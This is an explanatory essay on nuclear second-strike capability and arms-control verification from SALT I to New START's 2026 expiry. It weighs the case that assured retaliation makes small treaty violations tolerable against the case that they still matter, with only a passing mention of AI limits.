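# Assured nuclear retaliation, tolerance of small treaty violations, and whether AI has an equivalent

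## Nuclear retaliation and the treaties that limited it

Assured retaliation, or second-strike capability, is a state's ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States and the Soviet Union both had it by about the end of the 1960s. From 1972 to 2010, Washington and Moscow signed a series of treaties that capped their long-range nuclear forces, although neither could check the other's compliance perfectly. Many supporters thought this tolerable because a few hidden missiles would not save a cheater from retaliation. Compliance with the international limits now proposed for artificial intelligence (AI) would be similarly hard to check, and it is an open question whether anything would make a small amount of cheating as harmless.

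### First strikes and the forces that survive them

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. Its targets are missile silos, submarine bases, bomber airfields and command posts. Targeting these instead of cities or the economy is called counterforce. It requires many accurate warheads, while a force meant only to retaliate against cities can be smaller and less accurate.

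A first strike has to succeed almost completely to be worth launching. An attacker that destroys nine tenths of a large arsenal may still lose its own cities to the remaining tenth. A leader who faces an opponent with assured retaliation therefore has little reason to strike first, and the opponent, knowing that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, has little reason to fire them early. Strategists call this condition strategic stability.

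Governments have always planned for more than retaliation. American planners have also sought damage limitation, the ability to weaken an enemy's nuclear forces by destroying them on the ground, intercepting them in flight or disabling them by other means. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), from a Washington group that favours arms treaties, calls such requirements a key driver of past arms races. When one side adds warheads to destroy the other's missiles, the other side has a reason to build more missiles. In August 2026 NBC News reported that a Pentagon strategy review would give damage limitation less weight. Elbridge Colby, one of the two officials in charge of the review, said that month that nobody could "absolutely dominate" when both the United States and China had nuclear weapons.

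A force is survivable if an attacker cannot expect to destroy it in a first strike. How survivable a weapon is depends mostly on where its owner keeps it.

Silos do not move, and both sides know where they are, but concrete and steel protect the missile against anything except a close hit. An attacker therefore has to use several accurate warheads on each silo to be confident of destroying it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists 396 deployed American silo missiles in September 2022, with one warhead each. At two warheads per silo, an attacker would use 792 warheads to destroy 396. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent*, from a think tank that argues for a strong nuclear force, emphasizes how many warheads an attacker would need and concludes that silos reduce the temptation to strike first. That holds for missiles with one warhead. But the United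 States from 1970, and the Soviet Union from the mid-1970s, deployed missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). A silo missile with ten warheads is a far better target, since two incoming warheads might destroy all ten, and a far better counterforce weapon, since its ten warheads could attack five silos.

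Bombers on a runway are easy to destroy. During the Cold War the United States kept some of them armed and ready to take off on warning. Today neither the United States nor Russia typically keeps nuclear weapons on its aircraft, so bombers would add little to retaliation after a surprise attack. With a few days' notice, crews could load the bombers and scatter them across many airfields, which would make them harder to destroy.

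Mobile missiles travel on trucks or railway cars. Their launchers have almost no armour and are easier to destroy in garrison than silos are. Once they have dispersed into forest or along a rail network, the attacker no longer knows where to aim. The Soviet Union relied on mobile missiles much more than the United States, which never fielded an intercontinental one.

Missile submarines at sea are the hardest nuclear forces to find. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States has 14 missile submarines, with an average of 90 warheads each. In September 2022, submarines carried 981 of the 1,420 American warheads that counted under treaty rules. Submarines in port are as exposed as any other ship. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*, with figures from about 2021, listed 12 submarines in operation, with only four or five on constant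 alert in their patrol areas. At 90 warheads each, those four or five would carry 360 to 450 warheads that a surprise attack would be unlikely to reach.

Hiding nuclear weapons from an enemy's targeting staff makes treaties harder to verify, because it also hides the weapons from anyone trying to count them. Submarines are mostly an exception, because they take years to build in shipyards that satellites can watch, and they all eventually return to port. Missiles on trucks are much easier to build and store out of sight, so the 1991 START treaty had special rules for mobile missiles.

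### What the treaties counted, and how each side checked

The negotiators of the early 1970s counted launchers: silos, submarine tubes and, later, the vehicles that carry mobile missiles. They chose launchers mainly because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, but not missiles stored in warehouses or warheads inside nose cones. The number of launchers also roughly limited how much either side could fire in the first hours of a war. MIRVs made launcher counts a poor measure, because either side could multiply its warheads many times over without building more launchers.

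START dealt with this by attributing a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many it actually carried. Multiplying that number by the number of missiles deployed gave the treaty total. New START, the 2010 successor, counted the actual re-entry vehicles on each deployed missile (the shells that protect warheads during descent through the atmosphere), but kept an arbitrary rule for bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) explains that each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry as many as 16 to 20, because inspectors would have found no weapons on board to count.

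Neither treaty limited warheads in storage. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the American military has about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 are deployed, including weapons at bomber bases that New START did not count individually. New START also did not limit non-deployed missiles, meaning those in storage, transit, testing or repair and not on an operational launcher. It required the parties to label these missiles, report their locations and keep them away from deployment sites. It also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, to make breakout harder. Breakout is a rapid move beyond agreed limits, open or secret, to gain an advantage before others respond. Spare missiles are much less useful for breakout without spare launchers.

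Monitoring is the collection of evidence about what the other side is doing. Verification is the judgement, from that evidence, of whether the other side is complying. This judgement is partly political, because officials must decide how much doubt they can accept (American administrations used "adequate" and later "effective" verification as their standard). The oldest monitoring tools are national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. The 1972 agreements relied on these alone, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide its forces from them. Later treaties added on-site inspection. Under New START, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at operational bases, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its re-entry vehicles under covers that concealed the design, and eight were at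 sites that held only non-deployed systems. Inspectors could check only a small sample of the force, but much of the inspections' value was in deterring violations, because a government that put extra warheads on its missiles could not know which missile the inspectors would choose.

### The treaties from 1972 to 2010

| Signed | Treaty | Central limits for each side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
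| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | A freeze on missile launchers: 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet on land; up to 710 American and 950 Soviet on submarines | A five-year agreement, which both sides went on observing after 1977 |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each; one site from 1974 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| 1979 | SALT II | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250; at most 1,320 of these with MIRVs or long-range cruise missiles | Never entered into force |
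| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| 1991 | START | 6,000 attributed warheads on 1,600 delivery vehicles | In force from 1994; expired in December 2009 |
| 2002 | Moscow Treaty (SORT) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads | New START superseded it in 2011 |
| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

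Talks on the first agreements began after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity with the United States and started to deploy missile defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The ABM Treaty is relevant because missile defences can weaken retaliation. A system that could stop a hundred warheads would be nearly useless against a full attack by thousands, but it might cope with the warheads that survived a first strike. Each side gave up all but token defences, which left the other able to retaliate.

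The INF Treaty was the first to require the two countries to destroy a whole class of missiles, and the first to let them inspect each other's missile sites. START built on that experience. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set much lower warhead numbers but, as Weaver (2026) points out in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, contained no verification provisions. The two countries could do without them only because START's inspections continued until 2009, and the prospect of losing those inspections led them to negotiate New START hurriedly.

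### The end of New START

Both countries met the New START limits by the deadline of February 2018, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for the five years its text allowed. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. It stopped exchanging data and continued to refuse the inspections it had barred the previous August, but said it would stay within the central limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for one more year after the treaty ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. President Donald Trump first called the offer a good idea. On the day the treaty expired, he wrote that the United States should negotiate a new, modernized treaty instead of extending the old one.

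No treaty has replaced New START. Within days of its expiry, Russia said it would keep to the old limits "as long as the United States does not exceed the aforementioned limits", in the words of Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov (CBS News, *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*). The United States has made no matching pledge. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If there was such a deal, it ran out in August.

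The presidents of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no time frame and included no plan for arms control talks, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. On 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the summit might become a starting point but that there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026). In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or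 More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirmed that no negotiations were under way in any format.

Either side could now expand its deployed arsenal quickly without building new missiles. The United States could go from 1,550 deployed warheads to about 3,500 by returning reserve warheads to its existing missiles, according to *Life after New START* by russianforces. Russia has reserves too, and Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned senators in February that it could outpace the United States in such a race. Weaver nevertheless argued against accepting Putin's offer. He thinks the United States will need more weapons than the treaty allowed as China approaches parity, and that the United States could not verify Russian compliance anyway.

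How much the second objection matters depends on when undetected violations do harm, both for warheads and for AI. New START's last years provide a real example. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* records that in January 2025, nearly two years after Russia had suspended its participation, the US State Department reported that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. The department also had high confidence that Russia had done nothing above the limits on a large scale. American intelligence could therefore rule out a large excess but not a small one. A few dozen extra warheads would have broken the treaty, but it is far from obvious that they would have let Russia do anything it could not already do.

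## The case that assured retaliation makes small violations tolerable

American officials who defended these treaties in the Senate argued that anything the Soviet Union could hide would be too small to matter. They did not promise to find every hidden missile. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, told senators during the SALT II hearings that Moscow was in a "double bind". Cheating small enough to stay secret would not be worth the political risk, and if it were large enough to affect the military balance, the United States would detect it in time to act. *The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quotes a description of this idea as the "basic canon of the arms control community".

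### Four premises

Brown's argument and its later versions rest on four premises:

1. The retaliatory force survives whatever the other side hides.
2. Damage beyond a certain level adds little.
3. A violation large enough to matter is hard to hide.
4. There is time to respond.

The first premise depends mainly on submarines at sea. A cheater with 200 hidden warheads could aim them at silos, airfields and ports, but not at a submarine whose position it does not know. A secret advance in tracking submarines would be far more dangerous than the warheads, so the argument applies to some kinds of violation much better than others.

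Extra damage adds little because a country has a limited number of large cities and industrial centres. If a hidden warhead destroys one more American silo, the United States loses one of the hundreds of warheads it could retaliate with. Supporters of a proposed ban on making bomb material reasoned similarly. According to SIPRI, they would have accepted monitoring with a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That would have allowed at least 1,000 extra weapons a year, and Brown warned that a president who accepted such a figure would suffer politically.

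This premise weakens as arsenals shrink. A hundred hidden warheads are less than 2 per cent of START's limit of 6,000 but more than 6 per cent of New START's 1,550. Five Republican senators argued in their minority views in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010) that the benefits of cheating rise as the number of weapons falls. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* similarly objected that START's inspections only had to make cheating insignificant at that treaty's higher limit.

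A large violation is hard to hide because it takes factories, transport, crews and bases, and satellites can watch most of these. But detecting a violation achieves little unless other countries can respond effectively. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recalled that when the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States could do little except publicize the evidence and prepare for biological attacks in a war.

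A small violation does no military harm, even if nobody ever detects it, as long as enough nuclear weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Detection and time to respond are reasons to think that a large violation would fail. They matter less if submarines alone could always retaliate with enough force, because even a large violation would then leave retaliation intact. They would still be useful in case that assumption about submarines turned out to be wrong.

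Brown's double bind depends on all four premises, and it also requires that the number of warheads a cheater can hide be smaller than the number that would change the outcome of a war. Suppose that monitoring reliably catches only violations of more than 500 warheads, and that 300 would be enough to change the outcome. A cheater could then hide 400 and benefit from them. Survivable forces raise the number needed to change the outcome, while satellites and inspectors lower the number that a cheater can hide.

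### From "adequate" to "effective" verification

Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, the United States considered verification adequate if its intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, or affected the strategic balance, early enough for an effective response. Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT delegation, and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the US arms control agency. SIPRI links this standard to confidence in assured retaliation, arguing that a state with a secure retaliatory force can tolerate even fairly large shifts in the balance.

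The Reagan administration dropped the term "adequate" verification and revived "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, still wanted to detect real threats in time, but he also wanted treaties that would create fewer ambiguous situations. SIPRI's chapter describes the change in wording as little more than a symbolic break with earlier presidents.

Paul Nitze's definition, which became the standard one, suggests that this was largely right. Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the INF talks opened in 1981, told the Senate hearings on the treaty in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant move beyond the limits early enough to respond and "thereby deny the other side the benefit of the violation". This is very close to the SALT standard. The main addition is that the response must leave the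 cheater no better off.

The response window runs from the start of a violation until a response can no longer deny the violator the benefit. If a violation takes five years to pay off and a response takes two, monitors have three years to detect the violation. If the response takes six years, even immediate detection is too late.

The standard has changed little since. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes it as confidence in detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset any threat they create. Secretary of State James Baker added in 1992 that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations, and Gottemoeller (2010) repeated this criterion when defending New START.

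Nitze also explained why the INF Treaty met the standard although the Soviet Union might keep some of the banned missiles. In *Beyond the Summit*, a speech given a week after the signing, Nitze (1987) conceded that nothing could guarantee against a hidden missile, but argued that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed. Belcher (1988), in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*, reported that Nitze told the Senate hearings in January that a significant secret force would be possible only at great cost and risk, and "with steadily decreasing reliability". Senator Jesse Helms was unpersuaded, and cited military intelligence data suggesting that the Soviet Union might have up to 300 medium-range missiles beyond the 650 it had declared.

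The Soviet Union had undeclared missiles abroad. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23s, a type the treaty banned, and Washington learned for the first time that three Soviet allies had them. Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, puts the number at 72, about 4 per cent of the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. American officials called this a probable violation and pressed for the missiles' destruction, but refused to delay START over it. The case fits the argument well, because the United States missed a small stockpile for two years and did not think its security depended on finding it.

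Nitze's point about reliability is weaker for treaties that limit weapons instead of banning them. A missile hidden in violation of START could be identical to hundreds of legal ones, so legal test flights would maintain confidence in it too. Nitze told the same 1987 audience that START would need more extensive monitoring of factories because it would limit missiles without abolishing them.

### The odds of keeping a secret programme secret

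A large violation is unlikely to stay hidden, according to a calculation by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). They divided a new weapons programme into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and assumed that the United States would miss the research entirely. They gave the programme a 0.5 probability of escaping detection at each of the other four stages, so its probability of escaping at all four was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. They thought the real chances of detection were much better than 0.5 at each stage, and added that a major programme took at least ten years from research to deployment, which would leave plenty of time to react.

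Multiplying the four numbers is correct only if escaping detection at one stage does not change the odds of escaping at the next. That is doubtful because, by Milburn and Watman's own account, the same satellites watched factories, transport routes, test sites and missile fields. A government that had learned to evade them at one stage could probably evade them at another.

The effect can be large. Suppose that half of all secret programmes are well hidden and escape at each stage with probability 0.9, while the other half are badly hidden and escape with probability 0.1. The average at each stage is still 0.5, but the probability of escaping at all four rises from 0.06 to about 0.33. A government that knows its programme is well hidden has a probability of about 0.66.

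Dependence can also help the monitors, because an analyst who sees something odd at a test site will look harder at the factory. Milburn and Watman stressed that different sensors made up for each other's weaknesses, since infrared cameras work at night and radar works through cloud. The true figure could therefore be below 0.06 or several times higher, and their calculation cannot show which.

The calculation has two further problems even if the stages are independent. It counts detection during deployment as a success, although that may leave little time to respond. The probability that nothing is detected before deployment is 0.125. A cheater who builds more of an existing missile can also skip development and testing, which leaves only production and deployment to conceal and raises the probability of escape to 0.25.

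Milburn and Watman accepted that existing types were easier to hide and that the Soviet Union might secretly deploy 100 such missiles, which they considered a very small violation. But by their own list of warheads per Soviet missile type, 100 multiple-warhead missiles would have carried between 400 and 1,000 warheads. They did not ask whether that many would make a difference, so they did not connect the two halves of Brown's double bind.

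Random inspections come closer to independence. Suppose one Russian missile in ten carries illegal extra warheads, and inspectors check ten randomly chosen missiles a year. The chance that they miss every illegal one is about 35 per cent after one year and 4 per cent after three. If only one missile in a hundred is illegal, the chance of missing them all is still 74 per cent after three years. Such inspections find widespread cheating and miss isolated cases, which is what the argument requires.

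Actual inspections under New START were less conclusive. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that missiles of one type could legally carry different numbers of warheads, so a single wrong count might be an honest mistake. Some missiles would also be away on submarines or mobile launchers when inspectors arrived.

### The 2010 judgement on New START

The clearest official statement of the argument came in a classified report on verification that the State Department sent Congress on 12 July 2010, while the Senate was considering New START. The Washington Times (2010) obtained an unclassified section, in which the department wrote that Russian cheating would have "little effect if any" on the assured second-strike capabilities of American forces. The department also questioned whether Russia would gain anything by cheating or breakout.

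James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, explained the judgement to senators eight days later. According to the transcript, U.S. Strategic Command's *Senate Armed Services Subcommittee* (2010), Miller testified that even large-scale cheating would not affect the survivability and responsiveness of submarines at sea and bombers on alert. His claim was stronger than Brown's, because Brown had relied on detecting large violations.

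This argument depends mostly on the submarines, because American bombers no longer stood on nuclear alert in peacetime. Miller's claim about the bombers applied only to a crisis in which crews had had time to load them.

Defence Secretary Robert Gates reached a similar conclusion. In a letter reported by the Associated Press (2010), he wrote that he and the military leadership had concluded that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" under New START. The Foreign Relations Committee judged the treaty effectively verifiable, but admitted that it would be hard to determine with certainty how many deployed warheads or non-deployed mobile missiles Russia had. The Washington Times reported that intelligence analysts had also questioned whether the United States could detect cheating. Official confidence thus came more from the survivability of American forces than from an ability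 to count Russian ones.

### Spare warheads and production capacity

Officials also relied on two hedges. The more immediate was the ability to load stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. The United States planned to deploy its Minuteman III silo missiles with one warhead each, although they could carry three. Its submarines carry an average of 90 warheads on 20 Trident II missiles, each of which can hold eight, so filling every missile would add 70 warheads per submarine. Gates wrote in the letter, which Fox News (2015) also describes, that if Russia exceeded the limits, the Pentagon could put submarines and bombers on higher alert and arm them with extra warheads.

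America's ability to load spare warheads onto its missiles takes away much of a cheater's gain, because any secret increase risks a larger American one. This ability works against a gradual build-up but does little against a surprise attack, because submarines have to return to port for loading and crews have to open silos one at a time. In the meantime, retaliation depends on the submarines already at sea.

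The other hedge was the ability to make more weapons. Thomas D'Agostino, who ran the agency that builds American warheads, told the same hearing that a smaller stockpile would depend more on laboratories, factories and skilled staff able to respond quickly to technical or political change. The government planned to invest nearly $80 billion in them over ten years. Making more weapons takes too long to counter a threat within weeks, but it can counter one that develops over several years if intelligence agencies notice it early.

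Fox News' *US concludes that Russian cheating on nuclear arms treaty would not harm* reported in 2010 that Russia apparently lacked America's spare capacity to load more warheads, which was one reason Miller expected any breakout to have "at most, limited military significance". That advantage did not last, and Korda (2023), in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, estimated that both countries could roughly double their deployed forces.

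A hedge against cheating also looks to the other side like preparation for breakout. Before the New START talks, Russian officials rejected an American idea to limit only deployed warheads because they feared the United States could leave the treaty and rapidly load its reserve warheads, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future*. In the last days of New START, some Americans wanted to load that reserve. Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, urged the Senate to reopen four closed missile tubes on each submarine, 56 across the fleet, and to put more warheads on silo missiles, according to testimony reported in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

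### Why a harmless violation might still happen

At the 2010 hearing, Senator John McCain asked General Kevin Chilton, then head of Strategic Command, about the State Department's judgement, and Chilton agreed with it. McCain then asked what the point of a treaty was if cheating had no consequences. Chilton replied that cheating mattered but would not affect America's ability to deter Russia with an assured response. Miller added that any cheating would be politically significant.

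Chilton had given a better answer earlier that morning. Without inspections, he said, Strategic Command would have to assume the worst about Russian forces and might conclude that the United States needed more weapons, at greater cost. A treaty can be worth having for that reason even if no likely violation would endanger the ability to retaliate.

Defenders of these treaties often merged the claim that a small violation would do no harm with the claim that a state would therefore not bother to commit one. The harm depends on what the hidden weapons can do, but the decision to commit a violation depends on what the state's leaders believe, what else they want and what they expect to happen if they are caught. Leaders may think extra warheads are useful even when their opponents do not, or they may keep some as insurance against a future war.

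The first claim can even undermine the second. If the United States announces that small violations do not matter, Russia has less reason to fear a strong response to one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank critical of most arms control, asked what Russia would have to do for the State Department to call a violation significant.

The standards of the period mixed the two claims as well. Milburn and Watman defined adequate verification as a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. Nitze's definition concerns only whether the United States could respond, and the Foreign Relations Committee criticized it for leaving out deterrence. Nitze did say in the 1987 speech that the ability to detect and respond would deter violations. But nobody knows how likely detection must be to deter a violator. SIPRI suggests that an inspecting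 government might want a 90 per cent chance of detection when 30 per cent would be enough.

The committee did expect Russia to comply, largely for reasons unrelated to retaliation. Russia could not afford a larger force and would probably have cut its arsenal even without a treaty. It could also legally build up a reserve of warheads like the American one, which left it little reason to do so in secret.

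States have nevertheless committed violations with no obvious military benefit. INF Treaty inspectors found two missiles that should already have left a Soviet base, and others parked outside the sites where they were due to be destroyed. Hafemeister judges that none of the six confirmed violations was militarily significant and that most came from sloppiness or disagreements over procedure. The Soviet Union also built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of the ABM Treaty. The radar was impossible to hide and, in Hafemeister's judgement, of no significant help in shooting down American missiles, so on Brown's reasoning there was no point in building it.

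New START may have ended in the same way. The small excess of warheads that the State Department suspected for parts of 2024 could have been deliberate or a result of Russia replacing old missiles with new ones. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the department has since concluded that Russia probably exceeded the treaty's central limits more than once. The institute itself argues that Russia may have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western estimates allow, and could have loaded many of them onto missiles after inspections stopped in March 2020. An excess on that scale would mean that American intelligence had missed a large violation of the kind it had confidently ruled out.

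## The case that small violations matter even when retaliation is assured

Some American critics of arms control think the United States should respond to every deliberate violation, however small. They can hold this strict-compliance view while accepting that a few hidden warheads would not save Moscow from retaliation. They argue that violations do most of their harm in peacetime, and that Brown and Nitze considered only what hidden weapons could do in a war.

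Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, made this argument for the Heritage Foundation a few months before the INF Treaty. He listed the assumptions that he believed had led American officials to accept weak verification in the 1970s, including that the mere possibility of detection would deter the Soviet Union, that breaking an important treaty would be irrational, and that any secret advantage would be too small to matter. Dewey thought Soviet behaviour had refuted them all, citing mainly the Krasnoyarsk radar and a new mobile missile, the SS-25.

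### What a small violation can do

In a 1961 article that critics of arms control still quote, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that whether a violator gains depends on the political and military consequences once it is detected. A government that breaks a minor rule can find out at little risk how its rival will react, and a weak reaction may encourage it to try something bigger. Dewey thought Moscow had learned that it would face almost no penalty, since Western trade continued and arms talks had even delayed American weapons such as the MX missile. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, makes the same complaint about the American response to Russia's suspension of New START. The United States revoked inspectors' visas and stopped sharing data on missile locations and test flights, and she doubts that Russia cared.

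Small violations can also add up if governments settle them by loosening the rules. In December 1993 Russia sent a missile out of its factory at Votkinsk but would not let American inspectors use the full INF procedures on it. The two governments settled the dispute by reducing the inspectors' right to image the contents of a missile canister to "selective imaging". Schneider (2026), in *The INF Treaty and New START*, calls this an amendment that the Senate never approved. A series of such compromises could seriously weaken monitoring, although no single one would justify a crisis.

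A violation can also be much smaller than the breakout it makes possible. In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020), who had analysed the treaty for the Senate intelligence committee, thought Russia could evade its cap on launchers by secretly building extra launchers in ordinary-looking truck factories. A hundred illegal launchers might seem a modest violation, but in a crisis crews could load each one with a legal missile from storage. Smith also reports that American intelligence agencies thought Russia would rather prepare for breakout legally than cheat. If they were right, the preparations the treaty allowed were a larger danger than violations.

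Small violations are also evidence of other violations that monitors have not found. To address this, Baker added to the standard in 1992 that monitoring should detect "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security" (quoted in Hafemeister). Nitze's definition alone gave officials no reason to look for such patterns.

A pattern of violations is stronger evidence of a secret weapons programme than a single incident. Suppose American analysts put the chance that Russia has a large secret programme at 10 per cent. Suppose a Russia with such a programme would commit a marginal violation of a given treaty with probability 0.8, and a Russia without one would do so with probability 0.3, through carelessness or a dispute over wording. One marginal violation then raises the probability of a secret programme from 10 to about 23 per cent, and violations of three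 treaties raise it to about 68 per cent. The last figure assumes that the violations are independent. If one disorganized ministry caused all three, they are little more informative than one.

Deliberate cheating also shows that a country's leaders are willing to lie about a treaty, even if the extra warheads are militarily useless. If Russia cheated, Washington would have to take that into account when judging its leaders' other promises. Dodge quotes General Chilton as telling the Senate in 2010 that secret Russian deployments would concern him "due to the political significance of deliberate Russian cheating". This is consistent with his testimony that cheating would not affect deterrence.

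Critics also distrust the term "militarily significant" because officials can stretch it to excuse almost anything. If submarines at sea make even large-scale cheating harmless, as Miller testified in 2010, then hardly any number of hidden warheads could count as militarily significant. Gates based his confidence in New START on its verification rules and on the survivability of the planned American force. Dodge objects that officials kept saying there was little to worry about even after inspections stopped and the new American weapons fell behind schedule. She has a point about the inspections, but existing submarines still provide the survivability Gates mostly relied on.

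### Krasnoyarsk and the SS-25

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be built on the edge of a country and face outward. A radar deep inside the country that looks across its own territory is better placed to guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 465 miles from the nearest border, facing across more than 2,200 miles of Soviet territory. Satellites were bound to find a structure that large eventually, but according to Dewey it took about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and admitted the violation only in 1989.

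Dewey considered the radar militarily significant and Hafemeister did not. Dewey was right to worry about this type of violation, because a nationwide missile defence would weaken American retaliation itself. Large radars take longer to build than interceptors, so an illegal radar could be the first step towards breakout. But a single radar could do little against thousands of warheads when the Soviet Union had at most 100 permitted interceptors, all near Moscow. The Soviet Union did not go on to build a wider system.

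The SS-25 violated SALT II, which both sides had promised to observe although it never entered into force. The agreement allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its new type and then also tested the SS-25, which it described as a modernized version of an older missile. American sensors recorded the test flights, so the two sides disputed whether the missile counted as new.

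The SS-25 was mobile and, as far as American intelligence could tell, carried one warhead, although Dewey warned that it might carry two or three. Such a missile is hard to destroy in a first strike and poorly suited to launching one, so it did more to protect the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate than to threaten America's. Even so, President Reagan cited the SS-25 among other Soviet violations when he announced in 1986 that the United States would no longer be bound by SALT II.

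### The missiles that the INF Treaty banned

The 72 SS-23s in Eastern Europe were a more ambiguous case. The INF Treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and Moscow said it had transferred these before the treaty took effect to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, none of which had joined the treaty. Hafemeister notes that American negotiators never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing I missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with the United States. After East Germany revealed the missiles, Washington still concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith, but the discovery had few other effects.

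Russia's 9M729 cruise missile had far greater consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the American account of how Russia disguised it. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range of well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a missile intended for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal, but together they gave Russia a banned missile that it could fire from a truck. Russia denied this and said the missile's maximum range was less than 480 kilometres.

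American intelligence noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. The Obama administration raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. Russia apparently deployed the missile in December 2016, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019, eleven years after its first suspicions. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the State Department's senior arms control official, said that American missiles of the same range were only then near deployment. The United States detected the violation years before Russia had the missile in service, but its response did not deny Russia the benefit of the violation. By Nitze's definition, verification failed only if the violation was militarily significant.

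American officials disagreed about that. In early 2017 James Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, told the Senate that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", although it increased the risk to allies and could erode other arms control agreements. By October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable". DiNanno has since said that the United States left the treaty because Russian violations had created "an intolerable disadvantage". Russia had fielded more of the missiles in the meantime, but the change in language also supports the complaint that the standard is too flexible.

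Schneider's explanation for Russia's cheating is that leaving the treaty openly would have brought international criticism and freed the United States to build similar missiles, and cheating postponed both. A secret missile can therefore be worth having even if it does not change the outcome of a nuclear war, because the rival is still bound by the treaty in the meantime.

The violation might also have blocked a more important treaty, New START. Russia was already developing the 9M729 when the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. The treaty would have failed if seven supporters had voted no, and Smith is sure that the Senate would have rejected it if it had known about the missile.

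### Whether Russia exceeded the New START limits

The evidence that Russia exceeded New START's numerical limits is much weaker than the evidence on the 9M729. The State Department (2025) mentioned a possible small excess in its January report and said that, without inspections and Russian data, it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024.

Schneider cites no document for the department's reported 2026 finding of more than one probable excess. When the treaty expired that February, DiNanno spoke of "serial Russian violations", and Secretary of State Rubio wrote in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control* that Russia had flouted the treaty's terms for years, but neither said that Russia had exceeded the limits. CBS News reported that month that the department's latest report, from January 2026, estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded them.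 These statements are all consistent with a few small excesses. Devyatkin (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, says that both countries kept to the numerical limits.

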